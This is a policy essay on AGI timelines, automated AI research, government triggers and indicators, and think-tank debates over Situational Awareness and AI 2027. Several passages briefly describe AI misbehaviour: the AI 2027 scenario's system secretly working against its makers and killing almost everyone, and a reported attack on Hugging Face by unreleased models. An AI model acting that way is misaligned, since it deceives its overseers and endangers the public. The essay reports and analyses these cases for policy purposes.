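*Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) lists three open technical questions: how far current methods can go, whether future systems will remain tools, and how much AI can improve AI. On the last question, one of the clearer results at the time was that Google had used its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1 per cent, which saved millions of dollars.

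Two months later CSET held a closed workshop on the question for a day and a half, with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report broad agreement that runaway acceleration was possible and worth preparing for, but none on how likely it was. They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed:

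- In the explosion model, AI takes over a growing share of the research. A productivity gain of perhaps 20 per cent becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, because faster progress soon removes each new obstacle.
- In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more of the work, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, AI automates some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as devising a whole research programme. The human parts then limit the overall speed.
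- In the expanding pie model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central even if research moves very fast.

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If AI does nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster, research speeds up about 9.2 times, and even infinitely fast AI on that share could not raise the speedup above 10. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the last tenth. People who expect an explosion think AI will soon automate that too, while others think it contains the tasks hardest to automate.

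New evidence may not settle the disagreement over how fast AI will progress, because both sides can explain away results they did not expect. In 2025, for example, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress would see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, because coding may be unusually easy to specify and check, in which case success at it is weak evidence of success at the rest of the job.

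METR later found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. This could be the beginning of an explosion, but it is also consistent with a fixed bottleneck. If benchmark growth is a fair measure of research speed, Amdahl's formula gives the same 1.9 when AI does just under half of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Several more years of acceleration would be harder to reconcile with a fixed bottleneck, but by then officials would have lost much of their time to prepare.

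In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests testing whole outlooks instead of asking narrow yes-or-no questions. Each side would predict a set of indicators, and people would judge which outlook fit the data better. Ajeya Cotra, who disagrees with him about the pace of AI, proposes transfer learning, or how well a system applies what it learned in one area to another, as one test.

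Participants in CSET's workshop also disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Some found it self-evident that it would. Others thought that developers would first have to collect a lot of data from each new field, or that the AI would need slow trial and error in the real world, as human scientists do. If the second group is right, large effects outside the companies will lag behind automation inside them, and governments could use the delay to respond.

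### What to measure

Toner and colleagues propose three groups of indicators. One group covers broad abilities that automated research would probably require, such as completing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learning new skills on the job. Signs of these abilities could give early warning, but few good tests for them exist apart from METR's measurements of task length.

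Another group consists of benchmarks for research work, arranged as a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. The authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, so officials might see little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, the authors suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

The remaining indicators come from inside the companies and include how they split research budgets between staff and computing, whom they hire, how large a task their researchers hand to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of public ones. This information reflects real use, but it tends to arrive late. A company could sideline its researchers well before it changed its hiring. Companies also choose which of this information to release, sometimes to attract investment.

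Toner and colleagues warn that making disclosure compulsory could backfire. Some participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally, and strict legal duties might make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. CSET's options therefore include voluntary partnerships and invited testimony as well as mandatory reports, along with protection for employees who reveal serious dangers that are not illegal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on the workshop by proposing disclosure in five areas, including companies' progress in automating research, how they manage the risks and any incidents that result.

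### Steps that would be useful in most futures

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank, held a forum in the US Capitol for about 80 people, including two members of Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, partnered with FAS on the forum and helped fund it. FAS's resulting paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), advises officials to watch for specific capabilities instead of waiting for AGI. Speakers at the forum described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, as a "deception machine" that leaves governments unsure what is true, and as a system that automates AI research. An agency could look for each of these without deciding whether it was AGI, which helps if AGI arrives gradually or if people disagree about whether it has arrived.

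FAS wants agencies to define thresholds, such as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to military or strategic decision-making". That phrase is nearly as vague as "AGI", and some current systems may already qualify, but a capability is easier to test for than general intelligence. FAS also lists "no-regrets" steps, including independent government testing, war games, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, because most of the research is private, international and relatively open. Many believed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early, though this is true only if AGI is reasonably likely to arrive early.

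*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, recommends a goal that depends even less on forecasts. The goal is resilience, which the paper defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. A society that recovers quickly from cyberattacks or job losses would benefit even if AGI never arrived. The paper contrasts resilience with the "do-nothing" approach that governments took to social media and their present "wait-and-see" approach to AI, neither of which, the paper argues, has strengthened society. However, resilience is a poor guide to priorities, since retraining workers and securing power stations both count as resilience and compete for the same money. It would also be little help in a disaster from which nobody could recover.

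Some popular measures are useful only on certain timelines. Toner and colleagues suggest that limiting rivals' access to computing power could slow their automation of AI research. Ord warns that by 2035 export controls may have backfired, by giving China a motive and 13 years to build its own chip industry. That risk matters little to officials who expect AGI in 2028 and much more to those who expect it in 2040. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord recommended that governments prepare for both early and late arrival, by taking precautions now while also working on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

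### Setting a trigger

Broadly useful steps won't cover everything. Toner and colleagues also recommend "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in capability, but they do not specify what would activate them. FAS recommends observable signposts but gives no numbers for them. A trigger needs a number and an action to take when that number is reached, and the right number depends on how long the action takes.

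Toner and colleagues think that highly automated research would probably need AI that can reliably complete tasks that take people several months. Suppose the danger level is two months, or about 320 working hours, and the government needs a year to build up its testing staff. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during that year, so the government has to start when AI can complete 40-hour tasks. If the length doubles every seven months, the government can wait until AI can complete tasks of about 98 hours.

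The indicators in the table come from CSET's list, but the thresholds and actions are illustrative.

| Indicator | Threshold (illustrative) | Government action (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes reliably | 40 working hours | Start a one-year expansion of testing staff and secure computing, with money already approved |
| Human help that AI needs with research inside companies | At two companies, AI completes nine in ten week-long research tasks without help | Require confidential reports on how companies use AI in research |
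| Gap between internal and public models | A company has used a much stronger model internally for six months without releasing it | Have government evaluators test the internal model within 30 days |

Each row has practical problems. METR cautioned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so a government that wanted a 40-hour trigger would first have to pay for longer tests. The threshold for human help looks far from being met, given how often people still had to intervene in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks. But companies would supply the figures and could count easy tasks or leave out hard ones. The rule on internal models might do harm, because a company may hold a model back when it is unsafe, and a rule that makes delay burdensome would encourage the company to release it sooner.

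The threshold for each action should also depend on the cost of a false alarm. Hiring testers too early wastes some money, so a low threshold is reasonable. Mistakenly ordering a halt to a model's training would cost much more, so that order should require stronger evidence from more than one indicator.

### Does uncertainty give officials an excuse to wait?

Critics say this approach lets officials put off expensive choices. Ord, who supports planning under uncertainty, expects many government ministers to hear that experts disagree and then choose whichever timeline they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other ministers may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks it probably won't until events are already under way and only the bluntest responses are left.

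Careful wording can make this easier. CSET's summary contains the phrase "no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau". A minister who wanted to wait could quote that as reassurance and omit the summary's earlier warning that extreme scenarios are possible and warrant "preparatory action now". Ord predicts how ministers will behave but gives no cases, so this danger is plausible rather than proven.

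Defenders of the approach can reply that triggers commit officials in advance. A minister who accepts the 40-hour threshold today will find it harder to call the evidence too uncertain once AI reaches that threshold. This works if the trigger takes effect without another decision, as it would under a law that releases money when an evaluation centre reports a certain result. A legislature could repeal such a law, but the repeal would be public. A strategy that only promises to "review options" at the threshold would not commit officials to any action. Several AI companies' safety frameworks already use automated research as a trigger for stricter security, but the companies can change these triggers themselves, and Toner and colleagues regard the frameworks as undeveloped.

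A trigger needs an equally clear action. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It also warns that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A government that has already worked out a narrower response is less likely to adopt a broad ban.

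Even a precise trigger with a funded response can fail if the government never gets the data, since companies hold most of the figures. If a company has not reported by a set date, the rule could require the government to act as though that company had passed the threshold. Companies would then have a reason to report, and officials could not use missing evidence to justify delay.

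## Who argues that AGI timelines are hype, and does the argument hold?

Some policy researchers think officials should stop organising their plans around AGI, even if those plans allow for a wide range of dates. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, counts "the AGI mythology" among the AI industry's false gods. A CNAS commentary calls AGI an arbitrary term, though CNAS takes AGI very seriously in other work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy.

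People who call AGI timelines hype may mean that AGI is too vague to guide policy, that the forecasts are wrong, that companies profit from making them, or that they distract governments from harms AI already causes. Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true when another is false. For instance, a company can profit from a forecast that comes true.

At least two free-market think tanks want officials to take AGI more seriously, even though AGI forecasts can be used to justify regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* criticizes the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan for not engaging with the problem of governing AGI. It puts the chance that machines will outthink their creators and act against their wishes at "likely not zero". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* gives three reasons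 why the plan was urgent: the unusual nature of AGI, competition from China, and barriers to adopting AI.

### Is AGI too vague to guide policy?

CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) appeared a week after the Action Plan and praised it for leaving AGI out. It argues that the term may matter to people in the industry but doesn't help a government decide how to use AI. Most definitions imply that society will change profoundly once AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. CNAS thinks this distracts from the careful, evidence-based adoption plans that the country lacks.

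Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives an example of how the meaning of AGI can shift within a single interview. The columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser on AI, first described it as AI that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better. Later they described it as AI that can do almost any cognitive task, and then as AI that exceeds people in some cases. They appeared to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio notes could describe a calculator.

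Some companies define AGI by how much money it can make. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested defining it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A system could pass either test without matching experts in most fields.

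Even an exact-sounding definition of AGI can be unstable. Some people define AGI as a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks. But automating a task tends to make it cheaper, and people then move to other work, some of it new. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the list of valuable tasks will keep changing and AGI, defined this way, will keep moving further away. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both are affiliated, summarises another of their essays as arguing that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold.

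This is a strong objection to any law or budget that takes effect "when AGI arrives", since people still disagree about whether it arrived in September 2026, but it is a poor reason not to prepare. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that nobody knows how to define AGI but that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes. Policymakers can do this by watching for specific capabilities, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

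### Are the forecasts wrong?

In a March 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Salvaggio asks why policymakers act as though AGI were imminent when most researchers don't believe it is. He relies on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now cites the same survey and adds that 84 per cent considered the neural networks behind today's large models insufficient.

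The article's title is about when AGI will arrive, but these answers are only about whether scaling will be enough to reach it. A researcher could doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI by 2030 because they think somebody will find a better method. The survey is reasonable evidence that many researchers in early 2025 thought AGI would need something more than scaling, but they answered before most of the progress of the past two years.

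An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law and policy, cites surveys that did ask about dates. On average, AI researchers thought the chance of fully automating human labour would reach 50 per cent in the 2100s. This is better evidence against short timelines, but full automation includes physical work and is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI. The article also makes the useful point that the right policy advice would change even if "AGI by 2027" were wrong by only ten years.

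Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start to use the products, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

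Their main historical example is electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars also took more than two decades to develop, because engineers couldn't safely let them learn by crashing.

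AI can also do well in tests but fail in practice. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

This argument is about AI's effects, so it doesn't contradict most company forecasts, which are about capabilities. AI could match human experts in 2027 and still take until 2050 to change most workplaces. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that they don't want readers to think of them as AI sceptics. Officials who cite them as evidence that AI has stopped advancing have misunderstood them.

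The main dispute is whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles itself. An AI system that could take over an accountant's job without changes to the office would spread faster than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, drug trials take time, and societies will rightly refuse to let AI experiment freely on people. These limits seem real, but they are stricter in medicine than in software.

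### How the claims compare with progress to late 2026

Recent evidence about what AI systems can do favours the companies. AI Now dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test of closed-ended questions. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent when that tier came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. AI Now can still argue that solving such problems is a long way from curing cancer, but the low scores of 2025 are no longer evidence that the technology is near its limits.

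METR's measurements of task length support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals, so the measurements may overstate progress in messier work.

The results for AI-written code are more mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claims Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But MIT Sloan reported in September on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this gap between capability and use.

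Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on adoption. They noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More firms use it now. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may need longer to see results, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect.

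Narayanan and Kapoor were too confident about automated AI research. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human help. About a year later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The acceleration is still short of what an intelligence explosion would require. METR's estimate was just under a doubling and covered one company for about a year, so it doesn't establish a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

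Kapoor and Narayanan have adjusted to some of the new evidence. In May 2026, they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Google also hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still accepted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

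Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in the original essay, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought human performance was already close to the limit in both. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

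This is evidence against the idea that people are already about as persuasive as anything can be. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because many people are happy to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test that used donations. To settle the matter, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, which would be hard to do ethically. Officials should probably stop relying on the prediction in the meantime.

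### Slow adoption and fast misuse

Slow adoption of AI is much less reassuring about security than about jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson drew this distinction in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), where he considered whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed that the economy looked normal so far, with average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify restricting what companies can release.

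Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), accepts part of this. They write that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think controls on access would delay it by only a few months, because rivals and freely available models catch up quickly. Nuclear controls can at least target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Governments that wanted a longer delay for AI would need much harsher measures,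 such as licensing every new model.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which would include AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They add that a delay of a few months could help if defenders used it well. Their approach is sensible, but it depends on patient coordination between agencies, which they say the US government is bad at. If the agencies can't coordinate, the government can only impose a crude restriction or do very little.

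A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's framework came two months later, in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. They had written in their guide that AI's risks appear when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. Governments that watched only for harms from products on the market would have missed the danger. The remedies may still be fairly ordinary, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring AI systems and giving them only the access they need, but companies have to do this during development as well.

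Some think tanks have separated the "normal technology" view from the view that AI is mostly hype. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* distinguishes between seeing AI as a mirage, as a normal technology and as an autonomous power. The report mostly uses the last two views to study global risks, and keeps the mirage view as a caution against exaggerated claims about particular products. The evidence as of 2026 supports using the mirage view for little more than that.

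### Do companies profit from the forecasts?

AI Now's best argument is that companies training very large models need huge investments in computing, and the promise of AGI gives investors a reason to keep paying before the profits arrive. AI Now cites press coverage of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a scientist who left OpenAI in 2024, which was worth $30 billion by March 2025. CNAS describes a similar effect on customers. When Amodei predicts that entry-level jobs will shrink dramatically, worried students and schools rush to adopt AI, and the companies get more users, data and revenue.

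The companies clearly benefit from these forecasts, but that doesn't tell an official whether the forecasts are true. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. If a company would announce that AGI was coming whether or not it was, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent after the announcement. If the company would be twice as likely to announce it when AGI really was coming as when it wasn't, the odds double from one in four to one in two, and the estimate rises to about 33 per cent. The profit motive is therefore a reason to give the company's word less weight and to look for evidence it doesn't control, but not a reason to lower the estimate below 20 per cent.

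AI Now supports its suspicion with a case from the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme did not meet its own goals, and AI Now notes that, like current AI development, it relied on more computing power and data. The case is a fair warning about combining national rivalry with technical promises. But scaling has worked far better in the past decade than it did then, so the failure is weak evidence about current forecasts.

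AI Now has less evidence that AGI forecasts bring companies lighter regulation. It argues that the forecasts make AI seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build AGI then another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive power and inaction to push American companies ahead. The link to AGI forecasts is plausible, but governments have often favoured important industries without any talk of AGI. AI Now also says that fear of powerful AI encouraged stricter export controls, which limit what American chipmakers can sell. The forecasts seem to have supported both looser and tighter rules, and AI Now doesn't show which effect was larger.

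### Does AGI crowd out present harms?

Salvaggio calls one version of this problem "generality debt". A government puts off a hard decision because a future AI system might solve the underlying issue, which gets worse in the meantime. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AI has a better chance. Even if AI invented a cheap source of clean energy, governments would still have to agree on where to build it and who should pay.

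AI Now also worries that if governments expect AGI to change everything soon, they will treat AI engineers as experts on medicine, education and work. Nurses with views on how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, would then find it harder to be heard. Salvaggio notes that unions have had little say in discussions of AGI, although most people expect it to transform work. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* goes further and calls claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the current social contract.

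The objection about expertise is convincing because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Even if it arrives in 2027, nurses will know things about hospitals that AI companies don't. Think tanks that run closed workshops with AI companies and security officials could easily invite nurses too.

It is harder to show that governments would do more about present harms if they ignored AGI. The critics give examples of people using AGI as an excuse, but they don't compare governments that talk about it a lot with governments that don't. The Action Plan is one small test, because it left out AGI. AEI describes the plan's focus as national competitiveness and near-term innovation, so the omission did not by itself turn the White House towards the harms that concern AI Now. Commercial pressure and rivalry with China can lead governments to neglect those harms even when AGI isn't under discussion.

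People who think AGI is far away also disagree about what to do. Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that America should stop obsessing over AGI, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Schmidt therefore agrees with AI Now about the term, although AI Now had attacked him for wanting more data centres. A legal review in Jotwell warns against reading Narayanan and Kapoor as opponents of all regulation. Their case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage, which legislatures can address without forecasting AGI.

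## How did think tanks respond to Situational Awareness and AI 2027?

Two widely read texts presented short timelines as a race with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the next few years, in April 2025. Both describe AI that overtakes human experts in about 2027 and soon improves itself rapidly. Some think-tank analysts thought 2027 was too early, but most replies were about strategy and questioned how much the first country to build AGI would gain.

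### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page text, so he stood to profit if investors came to share his view.

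Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. He measures it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to the summary in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), computing power and better methods each add about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. Together they increase effective compute about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years.

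Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing practical limits on what a model can do, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out long tasks. He judged that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and that another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run vast numbers of AIs as researchers at once, which he thought might make a decade of progress in a year.

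*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard of his predictions, rates the compute extrapolation as unusually well calibrated. But compute is only an input, and the trend could continue exactly as he drew it without producing AGI in 2027. To get from compute to ability, he compares models to schoolchildren, which is not a measurement, and a model can pass a student's exams without being able to do the job that the student later gets.

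Aschenbrenner expected officials to realise what was coming and start some form of government AGI programme, which he called "the Project", by 2027 or 2028. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the AI companies would work with the state much as defence contractors do. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project" and his warning that, without better security, American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily check the warning, because a successful theft might remain secret.

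### The scenario in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI agents help it improve its training methods 50 per cent faster than it could without them. That year China gathers most of its computing power into one national effort, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model.

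In AI 2027's scenario, a company called OpenBrain has an AI system in March 2027 that writes code better than any human, and it runs 200,000 copies. Research speeds up only about fourfold, because the company has to wait for experiments to finish and because good programmers don't always know which experiment to try. By September a newer system is better than the best human researchers at AI research as a whole, and research runs at about 50 times its original pace. If automated work takes no time, Amdahl's law implies that a quarter of the original work still takes as long as before at a fourfold speedup, and only 2 per cent does at a fiftyfold speedup. The scenario therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all of the hardest part of research in about six months.

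In AI 2027, a memo leaked in October shows that the newest system may be working against its makers. A small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether America can risk slowing down when China is only a few months behind. In one ending, the committee continues to race, and the AI kills almost everyone by about 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, builds a system it can control and keeps America's lead.

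When AI 2027 came out, two of its authors had median forecasts for AGI that were later than the year in its title. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's was later still. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his to about 2030. In April 2026, after several months of fast progress, both moved their forecasts earlier.

In early 2026 the AI 2027 team also graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but it covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI automates research. The predictions that matter most to governments are about what happens after that.

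### Why national-security readers paid attention

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* give officials an adversary, a deadline and a decision, while company forecasts give them a date but no obvious role. A reader of *Situational Awareness* might have to protect laboratories from Chinese spies and set up the Project, and a reader of *AI 2027* can imagine sitting on the committee in October. The race also explains why a government could not simply wait to see whether the forecast came true, which a date alone does not.

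Vice President JD Vance made the clearest statement by a senior official. In May 2025, he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The guest was Kokotajlo, so the paper was *AI 2027*. Vance said he worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue if America paused.

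His answer closely resembles the committee's dilemma, but he may not have taken the idea from *AI 2027*, because many people in Washington already feared a Chinese lead before it appeared. He also did not endorse its dates, and the AI Action Plan published two months later left AGI out.

Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024. She had advised the White House during her father's first term but no longer held a post. Her recommendation shows that the text had reached someone close to the future administration, which is much weaker evidence than a statement by a serving official.

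### Agreement and disagreement about the forecasts

Some think tanks already agreed with parts of the argument. SCSP's January 2025 memo called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, much as Aschenbrenner had, and a congressional advisory commission had recommended something similar two months earlier. An April 2025 CNAS report predicted that AI would "revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". These similarities do not prove that anyone borrowed from Aschenbrenner.

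The essays that RAND and Perry World House published in September 2025 include three very different forecasts. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Sarah Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years.

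Brundage thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That appears to have been too early for coding, since OpenAI's research system still often needed human help in mid-2026, according to the company's own figures. His forecast for the end of 2027 could still come true, but he seems to have underestimated how long the last part of a job takes to automate.

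Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the forecasting more directly. In their essay on AI as a normal technology, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, they expected decades of gradual change. But in November 2025 both sets of authors published a list of points they agreed on in the magazine Asterisk, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. People who expect one in two years can therefore support the same monitoring as people who doubt it will ever happen.

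The dates also lead Kreps and Brundage to different views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race might be safer if each side could see the other's progress. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because companies cut corners on safety and security when they compete. He points out that leading developers already say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

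Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can observe benchmark results, computing power and other signs of progress. A race makes companies and governments less willing to share this information, so the speed she recommends could undermine her own assumption. Brundage's concern does not depend on an assumption this optimistic, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of security failure he warned about.

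### Would the first country to build AGI win?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the case for a race. One is that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate every rival. Without this assumption, losing the race is much less frightening, because a country can be the second to get a technology like electricity or computers and still do well.

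Mitre objected to a Manhattan Project for AGI because it might provoke China, but he largely didn't challenge this assumption. He made no claim about dates either. When his RAND interviewer asked for the most plausible path of AI over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He added that technologists who sound the alarm are "a little out of their depth" on national security, and that many national-security people haven't kept up with the technology.

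In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the assumption itself, citing Aschenbrenner as someone who compares AGI to the nuclear revolution. Fearon thinks AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak country can make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from the United States. A country that used AGI to grow enormously rich would still risk losing its cities if it invaded a nuclear-armed rival.

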